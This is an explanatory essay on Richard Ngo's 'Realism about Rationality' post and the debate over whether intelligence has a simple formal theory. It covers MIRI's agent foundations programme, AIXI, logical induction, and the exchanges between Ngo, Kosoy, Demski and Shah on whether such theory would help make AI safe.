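# Richard Ngo's "Realism about Rationality" and the debate over formal theories of agency

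## What Ngo's post claimed and the research it questioned

The debate over "realism about rationality" concerns whether intelligence has a compact theory, as motion does. A physicist can define momentum as mass times velocity and prove things about it that hold for both planets and billiard balls. Nobody can yet do the same for intelligence, and people who work on AI safety disagree about whether anyone ever will. Richard Ngo, a researcher in that field, introduced the phrase in a September 2018 post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Ngo, who has since moved close to the view he was criticising, thought that many people on the forum assumed that such a theory exists. He traced his doubts about a research programme called agent foundations to this assumption.

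### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is the search for mathematical theories of reasoning, decision and goal-directed behaviour that could serve as groundwork for safe AI. For many years its centre was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argued for this research on the grounds that testing cannot justify enough confidence in a machine smarter than its makers, because the machine may find strategies that no tester imagined. According to the paper, the makers also need a precise statement of the problem the machine has to solve and an explanation of why that machine would solve it. The explanation has to wait until the machine exists, but work on the problem statement could start at once.

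Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no position on the board dictates the next move. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that overcomes this objection by laying out every possible continuation as a branching tree, then working back from the ends to find the best move. No computer can build the whole tree, but without the idea of one it would be hard to say why any practical shortcut should be trusted.

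The research Ngo questioned had some theory to start from. An expected utility maximiser is an idealised agent that assigns each possible outcome a probability and a utility (a number for how much the agent prefers it), then picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, staying dry without one has utility 10, and getting wet has utility 0. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it yields an average of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. Real people often choose differently from an expected utility maximiser, which leaves open whether they should.

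Unlike the walker, who knew the odds, the agent in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, starts out knowing almost nothing about its surroundings. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and discards those that conflict with what it has seen. It weights the rest by simplicity, halving the weight for each extra bit of program length, and then takes the action with the highest expected reward. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) argued that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", but also that it is uncomputable, meaning that no computer, however large, could run it. Hutter's simplified version, limited to programs of at most l bits and t steps, is computable but takes time on the order of t × 2^l, which is far beyond any physical machine for programs of even a few hundred bits.

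MIRI's researchers had a different objection to AIXI. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compared it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses the buttons but is not in the game. A real agent is part of the world it reasons about, so it is smaller than that world, made of the same stuff, and able to alter itself. This causes problems for standard theory. Suppose an agent must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If it understands itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $10, it assigns zero probability to taking the $5, and the usual formula for the value of taking the $5 divides zero by zero.

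Switching from probabilities to proofs does not help. Suppose the agent takes the $5 if it can prove that this pays more than taking the $10, and otherwise takes the $10. Given enough time to search, it surprisingly does prove that if it takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing. It then takes the $5, which makes the second statement true, since logicians count an "if" sentence as true whenever the "if" part is false. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, guarantees that such a proof exists.

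Agent foundations researchers routinely work on puzzles like this. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, described the work as reading mathematics books, "pacing around thinking really hard", and trying to prove theorems, with no experiments. Demski and Garrabrant criticised AIXI but wrote that it gives them a real understanding of how an agent outside its world would work. They wrote that they want the same understanding of an agent inside its world, and the programme is a bet that such an understanding can be found.

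### Executable philosophy

Yudkowsky used the broader term "executable philosophy" for the attitude behind such work. His Arbital page *Executable philosophy* gives two motivations, both covered by the word "executable". The concepts in a philosophical analysis must be usable in writing programs, as code is something programmers execute. The answers must also arrive within years or decades, as they would for an entrepreneur executing a plan, whereas academic philosophy can go on for centuries.

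The page's main example is again chess. A philosopher could write twenty pages analysing what makes a move "good" in terms of which moves are "better" than others. The analysis might be coherent, but it would bring the philosopher no closer to a program that plays chess, because the philosopher hasn't explained how to compute "better". Yudkowsky also warned against the opposite mistake of finding one thing that a program can compute, such as control of the centre of the board, and declaring that to be all there is to a good move.

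He treated free will the same way. He would ask what algorithm in the brain produces the feeling that free will conflicts with determinism, rather than whether the two are compatible. This question has an answer even if "free will" refers to nothing coherent, because some process in the brain certainly produces the puzzlement. One reader doubted that the method would work for other questions, and asked in a comment how one would translate into AI terms a question such as when one thing counts as part of another.

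To move quickly, Yudkowsky took some premises as settled, including that human thought is computable, meaning that some program could in principle reproduce it. This premise is weaker than it may look, because something computable need not be simple. A telephone directory is computable, since a program can print it, but any such program has to be about as long as the directory. The standard measure of this is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols. The shortest program that reproduces a human mind could be enormous.

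There is a theorem to this effect for prediction, one component of intelligence. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, took an arbitrary computable predictor and built a binary sequence to defeat it by running the predictor at each step and outputting the symbol it did not predict. The predictor is wrong every time, although the program that generates the sequence is barely longer than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence, so a predictor able to learn all sequences up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex, even with unlimited data and computing time. Legg's result is a good reason not to infer a compact theory of intelligence from computability, but it doesn't rule one out, because a mind only has to cope with the world it lives in, and a short theory could describe long programs.

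Yudkowsky's camp has since conceded something similar about particular systems. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that intelligence is understandable in principle but allows that a large language model may have no description that is both complete and short.

The page on executable philosophy was written before Ngo's post and does not answer it. Ngo could have accepted all of the page's premises about physics and computation and still doubted that there is a simple theory of the program behind human thought.

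### Earlier versions of the doubt

Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár had raised the question before Ngo in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (2010). They contrasted a compact theory of intelligence, like special relativity, with a "Swiss army knife" of special-purpose tricks, and judged that the evidence weakly favoured the compact theory. For instance, brain size correlates with intelligence both within and across species, as one would expect if evolution can improve a mind by adding more of the same parts. Ngo had not seen their report when he wrote his post.

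In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of MIRI, published his reservations about MIRI's theoretical work. He had found no case of anyone using a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to fix or prevent a problem in it, and he thought training systems to reason as humans do looked more promising. He estimated about a 10% chance that MIRI's work, even once mature, would significantly help researchers build safe AI.

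### The post

Ngo (2018), in *Realism about rationality*, compares three properties that people ascribe to things in order to predict them: momentum, evolutionary fitness and intelligence. Fitness is as useful to biologists as momentum is to physicists, but no biologist can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Ngo did not think this gap was temporary, because fitness depends on the organism's whole body and genome and on its surroundings. The thick coat that saves an animal in the Arctic would kill it in the Sahara. A realist about rationality, in Ngo's sense, expects intelligence to turn out like momentum, whereas Ngo expected it to turn out more like fitness. He modelled the name on moral realism, the view that there are moral facts whatever anyone thinks of them.

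He then listed nine ideas that seem natural to someone with the realist mindset. Two are about intelligence. One is that a simple yet powerful theoretical framework describes human intelligence, or intelligence in general. The other is that artificial general intelligence will very likely be an "agent", a system with goals that it acts to achieve.

Ngo did not count AIXI as the simple yet powerful theory he doubted, even though its definition fits on one line. He would not call physics a simple yet powerful description of biology either, and for the same reason. Every cell obeys the laws of physics, but someone who knew only those laws would have no idea why animals have kidneys. Similarly, AIXI succeeds by running through every possible program, which explains little about how a mind with limited time and memory thinks. Ngo and MIRI agreed that AIXI falls short, but Demski and Garrabrant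 took it as a model of the kind of understanding to aim for, while Ngo did not regard it as a step towards the theory he doubted.

A larger group of ideas concerns decision and belief:

- There is an "ideal" decision theory, a single correct rule for choosing.
- Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer) and Kolmogorov complexity are foundational for the theory of knowledge. AIXI builds this in when it measures the simplicity of a hypothesis by the length of a program.
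- Given certain evidence, there is an objectively right degree of confidence to have in a claim, even for a reasoner with limited computing power.
- Aumann's agreement theorem is relevant to humans. The theorem states that two ideal reasoners who start from the same prior probabilities, and whose current estimates are common knowledge between them, cannot disagree. Yudkowsky once cited it to a man who had suggested that they agree to disagree.
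- Contradictory preferences or beliefs are really bad, even when they lead to no clear harm.

The usual argument against contradictions is that other people can exploit them. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original fruit, three pence poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump, and they call the equivalent with bets a Dutch book. Ngo wrote his item to exclude such cases. He supposed a person who is already good at avoiding them, and in effect asked what objection to inconsistency remains.

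The remaining two ideas are about morality. One is that morality resembles mathematics, in that some kinds of moral reasoning are simply correct. The other concerns coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. A realist finds it plausible that this idealised reflection is well defined, and that its conclusions would depend little on morally arbitrary details of the process.

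Ngo argued against the mindset by pointing out that intelligence in humans and animals is very messy, as are human concepts and inferences. Neural networks, the closest replica of it that anyone had built, are messy too. He granted that human intelligence works in many domains for which evolution never prepared it, which suggests something general underneath. But an animal can also thrive in an environment new to its species, as rabbits did in Australia, and nobody concludes from this that fitness has a simple formula. The comparison weakens the evidence for realism but does little to show that realism is false, since a simple theory can still describe a messy object, as his critics soon argued.

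In daily life, people treat one another as consistent agents with beliefs and goals, and this model predicts behaviour well enough. It may become unreliable when someone extrapolates from it, by imagining a vastly smarter agent with the same beliefs and goals or by founding a moral theory on it. Ngo asked whether the model is like Newton's physics, which is slightly wrong but fails only at extremes, or like a caveman's intuitions about how objects move, which work well in his surroundings but are useless for reasoning about outer space.

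Ngo tried to weaken the reader's confidence with a popular metaphor from psychology, in which a rider, deliberate thought, tries to steer an elephant, our fast and automatic reactions. Most people who use the metaphor identify with the rider. Ngo suggested identifying with the elephant instead, and regarding the rider as mostly a machine for inventing justifications, one that "occasionally also does useful maths". He thought the question of what a person would want after ideal reflection may then feel less well defined, because it is less obvious who is supposed to be doing the reflecting.

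A conversation with a friend prompted the post. Ngo had said that evolution gave people a jumble of moral intuitions, and that it was fine to accept some contradictions among them. The friend objected that this was like having an intuition that 51 is prime and adopting it as an axiom (51 is 3 × 17). Ngo replied that morality is more like taste in food, where a person may want their tastes to be consistent but ignore that wish if the tastes are strong enough. The friend then argued that if Ngo were scaled up to run on a brain orders of magnitude bigger, the contradiction would break his thinking. Ngo answered that a much smarter agent might still be as oddly modular as humans are, and that there might be "no canonical way" to scale him up.

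That last reply matters because if equally reasonable methods of enlarging a mind lead to different values, then "what Ngo would want if he were much smarter" has no single answer, and coherent extrapolated volition has the same problem. The friend's argument that a contradiction would break a larger Ngo also assumes that there is one definite larger Ngo. Ngo said it was plausible that the methods would diverge, but he gave no argument that they would.

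Ngo called the post an attempt "to vaguely gesture at vague intuitions", and wrote that its main purpose was to explain his position, not to justify it. He did not call all nine ideas false or accuse the people who hold them of dogmatism, and he was glad that some researchers were working on AI safety from the realist side. The success of mathematics in describing the world made him optimistic about it in general. But he thought one should be less optimistic about using it to describe intelligent thought than that record suggests, whereas a realist would be more optimistic. In 2020 he restated the core disagreement as one about how much we can learn about the AI systems people worry about from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence.

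By then the argument had spread well beyond his list. Issa Rice's wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* treats it as part of the longer dispute over the value of MIRI's research. According to the page, the title includes "something like" because the participants also disagree about what they are disagreeing about.

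## Is there a simple general theory of intelligence to find?

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, made the fullest case that Ngo was wrong. She first argued this in comments on his post in 2018, then rebuilt the argument from scratch in a 2020 review. In her view, Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, should lead people to expect a simple theory of intelligence.

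### Kosoy's argument from simplicity

Kosoy starts from the rule that a theory should be no more complex than a specification of the things it covers. A theory of planets in general should be simpler than a detailed description of Earth, because the description needs extra information to pick out Earth from other planets. As science moves from fundamental physics through chemistry and biology to economics, it studies more and more particular things. Its theories come to include the information needed to pick them out, which is why economics is messier than particle physics.

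Kosoy compares a human brain to Africa. We don't expect a simple equation for Africa's coastline, since Africa is one arbitrary continent among all those on all the planets, but we do expect a fairly simple theory of planetary physics that would let us work out which coastlines are possible and which are likely. Kosoy thinks many of the brain's details are similarly arbitrary, resulting from the limits of neurons, the surroundings our ancestors happened to live in, and accident. Ngo had pointed to the messiness of brains and neural networks, but these are single points in the space of possible minds, and Kosoy wants a theory of the whole space.

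A general theory can still be messy. A theory of all possible markets, for example, would have to include many details about the people who trade in them. Kosoy therefore also argued that a theory of intelligence needs few such details. In Kosoy's view, physics is a set of theories and rationality consists of the rules for forming theories, so rationality comes before physics and must be at least as fundamental. One commenter objected that the world itself is physical and everything else is only a model of it. Kosoy replied that physics is a model too, and that Occam's razor applies to models, not to the world.

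She pictured the finished science as a tower. On the ground floor are AIXI, the theory of prediction that it builds on, and some general facts about limited computing power. One such fact is whether a program's running time grows polynomially (as n² or n³, say) or exponentially with the size n of its input, which is much the same on any ordinary computer. The exact number of steps depends on the machine, so it belongs one floor up. Higher floors add the hardware, the sensors, the goals and the environment, and each is messier than the one below. Scientists would still use mathematics on every floor, but on the higher floors it would be less accurate or require them to measure more numbers.

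Kosoy expected such a theory to classify agents by their qualitative properties, not to predict an agent's behaviour exactly. She thought exact prediction almost impossible by definition, because an algorithm that predicts an agent perfectly is in effect another copy of the agent. Abram Demski, the MIRI researcher who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, made a related point that a theory might be exact about how to build an agent from scratch, yet give only rough predictions about an arbitrary system that somebody else has trained. Issa Rice's wiki highlights this distinction.

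Ngo found Kosoy's argument somewhat persuasive but did not accept that intelligence must be simple because people need it to do physics. People also use mathematics to analyse tic-tac-toe, and mathematics is much more complex than tic-tac-toe. But that analysis takes only a small part of mathematics, and Kosoy could say that physics likewise takes only the simple core of intelligence. She would then be assuming that such a core exists. Another reader suggested that our knowledge of physics depends on rationality, while the existence of rationality depends on physics. Someone who shared Ngo's view replied that this might well be true without rationality having a simple core.

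This seems to be the weak step in Kosoy's argument. Intelligence may have a short specification, such as success at many goals in many environments, without there being a theory of it that anyone can use. The rules of chess and a description of Shannon's ideal player each fit on a page, but knowing both isn't enough to play well. Ngo had already set AIXI aside for this reason.

Ngo also replied that most human reasoning is nothing like mathematical proof. People link vague concepts and recognise useful patterns, and nobody was close to formalising how they do it. Kosoy answered that he was confusing a thing with its representation. Mathematicians can understand a learning algorithm perfectly well even if it contains no mathematics about itself, and the same could be true of a brain. Ngo agreed, but counted the failure to formalise the main part of human reasoning as some evidence that it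 can't be done.

They also disagreed about how much had been formalised already. Computational learning theory includes proofs about how much data an algorithm needs before its predictions carry over to new cases. Ngo accepted the theory as evidence for realism but thought it had played no important role in the success of deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Kosoy thought it had played a minor role. Her example was deep Q-learning, which is based on Q-learning, an older method that learns by trial and error how valuable each action is in each situation. Q-learning provably finds the best actions if it tries every action in every situation often enough. Deep Q-learning replaces the table of values with a neural network, and in general the proof no longer applies.

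### Do better algorithms get more complex?

One commenter used to agree with Kosoy but changed sides after reading Ngo's post, because "algorithms don't get simpler as they get better". The commenter's main example was multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps to multiply two grids with n rows and n columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 steps. It divides each grid into four blocks and combines them with seven block multiplications instead of eight, but requires some extra additions.

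Later methods are even faster for very large grids, but far more complicated. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) describes how Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.48 with a technique called the laser method. A year later, Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published an algorithm that complemented it, and virtually every improvement since has combined the two. So the later methods share a core that mathematicians understand, despite their complexity.

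The commenter thought human intelligence might have no such core. Many problems share some regularities, such as the rules of probability, but each problem also has its own, and a program must also exploit those to solve it quickly. A mind might then be a long list of special methods that nobody can compress much.

Kosoy replied that mathematicians could understand matrix multiplication in either of two cases. There may be a best possible exponent (most experts guess 2) and an algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to it, simple enough for people to find and prove optimal. Or the algorithms may grow more complex without end as the exponent falls, in which case there should be a proof of this that people could also find. She thought the same of intelligence. Either there is a fairly simple and effective algorithm, or there is an endless series of better and more complex ones that are very hard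 to discover. In both cases she expected a theory that defines intelligence and predicts how it depends on program length and available computing power.

Kosoy's reply keeps the claim that there is a theory but weakens that claim. In the case of the endless series, the theory would explain why no short account of a good mind exists. She would count this as a success, but Ngo could accept it and still have doubts, because he was asking for a simple account of how intelligence works.

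The commenter then raised a case that Kosoy had left out, where a good algorithm is easy to find but proving anything about it takes long, hard work. Machine learning already produces such algorithms. Kosoy attributed the difficulty to the field being young, and noted that people built cannons before Newton's mechanics and engines before thermodynamics. The commenter thought that some complex things may be intractable. Kosoy's examples show that a theory can come after the machine it explains, but they are all from physics, where people did eventually find the theories.

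### The planets and the start-ups

A commenter called Villiam defended the realist side with a story about astronomy. Centuries ago, one group says that the planets must follow a simple mathematical rule, so they must move in circles, the simplest shape. Another group says that nature is too complicated for this and that every rule will have exceptions. The first group is wrong about circles, and patches its theory with circles upon circles before giving them up. But its successors, not the second group's, finally work out the orbits, because the second group "has no energy to move forward". Villiam thought the right time to drop a simple model is when there is enough data to build a more complex one.

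Ngo agreed about the planets but pointed out that their motion is relatively easy to formalise and that astronomers could not experiment on them. He asked what would happen if the two groups were sociologists studying what makes people happy, or investors trying to work out why start-ups succeed. The sceptics could then make progress by experimenting, as biologists and entrepreneurs do, while the others might spend years on elegant equations that rest on unjustified simplifications. He thought that choosing physics as the comparison was a good example of realism about rationality.

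Another reader gave an example from shopping. In a well-known experiment with jam, too much choice seemed to put customers off, and this became a general law in popular psychology. Supermarkets have since run thousands of trials and found that the effect depends on the product, the shop and the time of year.

A defender of Villiam objected that planetary motion is easy to formalise only now that someone has done it. This is fair, and it means nobody could have told in advance whether astronomy would be easy to formalise. The same is true of intelligence. Villiam's story is a good argument for letting some people look for a simple rule, since even a wrong rule can lead to progress, but it gives little reason to think a simple rule exists.

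### What the comparison with fitness shows

Kosoy also thought that Ngo was wrong to use fitness as his example of a property without a simple theory. Fitness is the expected number of an organism's descendants, which is precise enough under normal conditions for biologists to build mathematical models on it. Even momentum is less precise than it seems, because in general relativity a system's total momentum is well defined only in special cases. Physicists, biologists and economists all get useful mathematics out of somewhat fuzzy concepts.

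Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher who leaned towards realism, gave the Price equation as an example of exact mathematics about evolution. George Price published it in 1970. If offspring have exactly the same trait as their parents, so that the term for changes in transmission drops out, it reads:

change in mean trait = Cov(w, z) / mean w

Here z is the value of some trait, w is fitness (number of offspring), and Cov(w, z) is their covariance, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. It equals the average of w × z minus the product of the averages of w and z.

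Suppose a population has two equally common types. Members of one have trait 0 and leave 1 offspring each, and members of the other have trait 1 and leave 3. Mean fitness is 2 and the mean trait is 0.5. The average of w × z is (0 + 3) / 2 = 1.5, so the covariance is 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Dividing by the mean fitness of 2 gives a change of 0.25, which raises the mean trait from 0.5 to 0.75. A direct count gives the same result, since three out of every four offspring have trait 1.

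Kosoy's side can point out that the equation is exact and holds for bacteria as well as elephants, however messy their bodies are. Ngo's side can reply that the equation takes the number of offspring as given. To explain why the second type leaves three, a biologist has to study its body, predators and food, which the equation leaves out. When Kosoy defined fitness by descendants, Ngo answered that one could equally define intelligence as average performance on a broad set of tasks. That definition gives a way to measure intelligence, but Ngo wanted a model of how it works.

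Expected utility theory has the same gap. Once someone has supplied a 60% chance of rain, the walker with the umbrella can calculate the right choice exactly, but most of the intelligence goes into arriving at the 60%. Ngo thought that mathematical models of evolution are certainly true but "don't help you build better birds". Kosoy replied that they might help someone build better evolutions, and that a bird would need a messier theory of its own. The two largely agreed about what such mathematics covers but disagreed about whether that is the important part.

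### Does perfect intelligence make sense?

In 2020, after reading Demski's review of the post, Ngo decided that he had conflated understanding how a thing functions with understanding its nature. Someone can understand how electricity functions by learning how voltage, current and resistance are related, without knowing what electricity is. Understanding its nature means knowing that it is a flow of electrons, which explains cases that are puzzling in terms of circuits alone. Ngo had assumed that MIRI wanted to understand how intelligence functions, but the review persuaded him that MIRI was first trying to understand its nature.

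Ngo still thought MIRI was looking in the wrong place. He saw its work on AIXI, decision theory and logical induction (a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements) as studying the limit of ever greater intelligence. Einstein had made progress by imagining the limit of ever greater speed, but Ngo doubted that anyone would have discovered evolution by imagining organisms that live forever or have endless children. He granted that Thomas Malthus had arguably done something similar by following population growth to its long-run result. But Ngo thought the key insights came mostly from looking at real organisms, and he could make no sense of "perfect fitness" even with the help of evolutionary theory.

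Ngo now separated two claims. The first is about how lawlike the best description of working intelligence will be. The second, for which he kept the name "realism about rationality", is that intelligence is still well defined in the limit, which people call perfect rationality. A person can believe that some minds are more intelligent than others without believing in a perfect one. Ngo suspected that a perfectly rational mind, like a perfectly fit animal, is an incoherent extrapolation from a useful concept.

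Some philosophers have since questioned the idea of a single scale. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) contrasts the view that intelligence is one universal capacity with the view that it is many capacities, each dependent on context. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that AI is likely to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. If so, it may often be unclear which of two systems is more intelligent, and intelligence can have a limit only if minds can be ranked in some way. The limit can't be a computable mind that is best at everything, because Legg proved that every computable predictor fails on some sequence. AIXI avoids this problem because it is uncomputable and gives more weight to success in simple worlds than in complex ones.

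Ngo had a similar worry about human values. Kosoy had argued in 2018 that a powerful AI needs to know human goals only as precisely as they are defined, because if there is no fact about whether people prefer A or B, nothing of moral importance depends on the choice. Ngo replied that people may lack definite preferences even on questions that everyone considers very important, such as whether a vast population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, happier one. Kosoy thought people's answers would become more definite with time to deliberate, and that anyone who has to act must choose anyway.

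Demski agreed with part of Ngo's restatement, and had been working on agents that fall short of the ideal. But he denied that agent foundations is about the limit. He said researchers in the field inherited perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory, the standard theory of probabilities and utilities, and have been trying to break it down and fit it into the physical world. He thought the best example of this was logical induction, which Ngo had counted as work on the limit.

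In standard probability theory, an ideal reasoner is certain of every logical consequence of what it knows. It therefore assigns a probability of either 0 or 1 to the claim that some remote digit of pi is a 7. A real reasoner who has not computed the digit needs a probability in between. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI proposed in 2016 that such a reasoner should set its probabilities the way a market sets prices. A share in a mathematical sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and its price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for that sentence. Computer programs called traders buy and sell these shares while a separate process gradually proves more sentences.

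The reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profit at limited risk. A trader is efficient if its computing time grows only as a polynomial in the number of days, and its risk is limited if it never stands to lose more than some fixed sum. Suppose the market price stays at 30 cents for claims that various digits of pi are 7s, and these digits lie too far out for any trader to compute in time. If about one in ten is a 7, as with the digits people have computed, a trader that sells these shares gains an average of 20 cents on each. By keeping its open bets small until earlier ones are settled, it could make unlimited profit at limited risk. This can't happen with a logical inductor, so its price has to move towards 10 cents.

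Garrabrant and his colleagues also proved that a computer can run a logical inductor. Their algorithm simulates a growing list of traders and caps what each can lose. Every day it looks for prices at which the traders' combined bets would make almost nothing, whatever the truth is. These prices serve as its probabilities, and they don't have to be perfect on any particular day. Demski concluded from this that rationality is about how a reasoner improves, not an ideal it approaches.

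Ngo still had some reason to class logical induction with the study of limits. Its guarantee covers only the long run and doesn't limit how bad the prices may be on any given day. Demski also conceded that the algorithm needs massive computing power, because its designers started from idealised rationality and tried "to drag it down to Earth". Ngo liked the point that agent foundations is about limited agents, but he doubted that starting from an ideal would get far if the ideal itself was incoherent. He wrote that if AIXI isn't worth studying, its computable version probably isn't either, but added that he knew almost nothing about the computable version and had not yet made the argument thoroughly.

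Demski shared his low opinion of the computable AIXI, which he compared to forcing an uncomputable peg into a computable hole. He thought logical induction was different because its inventors had to solve new problems to make it computable. He also defended starting from probabilities and expected values, which gamblers and statisticians have used successfully for centuries without being ideal reasoners. The standard formula fails in the puzzle of the $5 and $10 bills, which gives Ngo's doubt some support, but Demski saw such failures as the reason to do the research.

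## Would such a theory help make real AI systems safe?

In a 2020 review, Demski said he did not like Ngo's post. Its defenders thought it had identified a common crux, a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the larger dispute. Demski said this question was not his crux and was probably not theirs either. He agreed with Ngo that rationality is closer to fitness than to momentum, but he thought agent foundations was worth pursuing anyway. He pointed out that biologists treat fitness as very important and don't seem to care much exactly how real it is.

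### Why biologists should want a theory of evolution

In Demski's analogy, MIRI's side tells biologists that they should want to invent the theory of evolution, because something ought to explain the many similarities among animals. The other side replies that biologists don't need to know about evolution.

He had expressed a similar view when the post first appeared. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) attributes to him a 2018 comment denying that there is "a true rationality out there in the world", a true decision theory, or even a true notion of intelligence. He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused about something even after accepting all that. AI safety seemed "fairly hopeless" to him while people were so confused about the things that words like "agency" describe.

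MIRI calls clearing up such confusion "deconfusion", and it need not end in a precise theory. In a comment on *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (riceissa, 2020), Ngo said he was very excited about deconfusion in general, but wanted it to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic. (HRAD, for "highly reliable agent designs", is another name for agent foundations.)

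### Shah's three claims

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a newsletter about the field, replied to Demski that a theory could exist and still not be worth looking for. From MIRI's research and its writing about strategy, he inferred that its researchers were unusually confident of three things:

1. People can learn more than they already know about the rationality of ideal agents, or perhaps of arbitrary ones.
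2. This understanding will allow people to build AI systems that they understand better than today's.
3. It will come in time to affect real AI systems, either because the problem is unusually tractable or because powerful AI is a long way off.

Shah agreed with the first claim, somewhat agreed with the second and disagreed with the third. The best argument he could find for all three together was realism about rationality. If intelligence had a theory like those in physics, finding it could make AI both more capable and safer, and might lead directly to a design. So the post described an idea that mattered to Shah, whether or not it mattered to Demski.

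Demski was also pessimistic about the third claim, but he was even more pessimistic about making AI safe without such a theory, so he worked on the assumption that the theory would be ready in time. He thought developers might well build capable AI "blindly", with enough computing power and tricks, but could not align it with high confidence unless they understood it better. This is a reasonable way for one researcher to choose a topic, but it gives someone like Shah, who thought other approaches had better prospects, little reason to join him.

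No one has found such a theory yet, while developers have kept making AI more capable by training neural networks. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI described its support for agent foundations in 2021 and 2022 as "smaller-scale". Later that year, Demski announced in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated its agent foundations team. He and Scott Garrabrant have since joined a new team at an organisation called Resolution. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen expects the new team to continue in the spirit of the old one. The closure is weak evidence about whether the theory can be found, since an institute can close a team for many reasons, but it makes Shah's doubt about timing look sensible.

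### What evolution did for medicine

Shah also questioned the analogy with evolution. GPS would not work without relativity, but he struggled to name any way that insights about fitness affect an ordinary person. He argued that a biologist who wants to know how antidepressants work should study what happens when an animal takes one, even though it would be fascinating to know what makes animals fit.

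He had first written "evolution" where he meant fitness, and Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, objected strongly. Pace thought it must have helped early medicine to know that a gradual process had shaped each part of the body to maximise reproduction. He compared it to improving a huge, strange piece of software, which is easier if you know which company wrote it, how and why. He hadn't looked into the history, but would have bet that the theory of natural selection had revolutionised medicine.

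Shah replied that the mathematics of natural selection, together with genetics, probably had been very influential, because it makes precise predictions. He thought the general insight would have achieved little without the mathematics. One commenter answered that nobody would have found the mathematics without first having the insight. This seems right, and it is a better defence of agent foundations than the claim that vague theories are useful in themselves. Shah had said he would be sympathetic to the argument that research on rationality yields intuitions that lead to more precise discoveries, but he didn't think MIRI was making that argument.

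Daniel Filan gave the example of antibiotics, which doctors try not to overuse because bacteria evolve resistance. Shah thought people would have discovered this without a theory of evolution, but later and after more deaths. He conceded that even an imprecise theory can help when people have to get everything right the first time. If AI becomes dangerous suddenly, there will be less chance to learn from experiments, and MIRI's strategy looks better by comparison, though Shah was still not convinced that it was the right one. Soares and Fallenstein had argued for agent foundations because of the same worry about relying on tests.

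Demski thought the important question was whether a theory of rationality applies to building intelligent machines. He denied that precision is what makes a science useful, since astronomy is very precise but has few industrial applications, while most of biology is about as messy as evolutionary fitness and has given us medicine. He thought evolution and astronomy have few everyday uses partly because they study such slow processes. People would need to know a lot about fitness if they sent ships to seed other planets with life and left it there for geological ages.

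### Layers that leak

Shah then restated his argument without the word "realism". He said that people build complicated things in layers, and that each layer relies on an abstraction, a simplified description of the layer below. Someone who writes x + y in the programming language Python can count on getting the sum. In the language C, an ordinary whole number usually can't exceed 2,147,483,647, so the programmer has to remember that a larger sum can come out wrong. Programmers call this a leaky abstraction, because its users must keep track of details that it should hide.

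Leaks in an abstraction are an especially big problem when many people work together, because everyone has to learn all the caveats. Shah concluded that people can build on an abstraction only if it gives extremely precise and accurate predictions. Logic gates, the basic switching circuits of a computer, meet this standard. Engineers have built search engines on top of them, with so many layers in between that it would be very hard to explain a search engine in terms of gates alone.

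Shah thought an imprecise theory could support only things "one level above" it. The advice about antibiotics is one level above evolution, because a doctor can explain directly that the drug kills the susceptible bacteria and the resistant ones multiply. He put real AI at least two levels above MIRI's theories. As Shah understood the plan, MIRI would develop a theory, AI researchers would use it to change machine learning, and the new machine learning would produce safe AI. He admitted that these are steps of inference and not quite layers of abstraction, but thought the same principle applied. If MIRI meant to do without machine learning, he would ask when its theory would account for the amount of computation required. He had weak confidence in all of this.

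Shah was more hopeful about other safety research that was equally imprecise, because it concerned AI systems directly and needed only one layer. His example, from MIRI's own list of resolved confusions, was the idea that we could always just unplug a dangerous AI. Thinking clearly about that idea already requires thinking about the AI itself.

Shah suggested that his real disagreement with Demski was over whether there is a theory of rationality precise enough to build hierarchies of abstraction. He guessed that there isn't, and that Demski would guess there is. Demski agreed that this was the crux.

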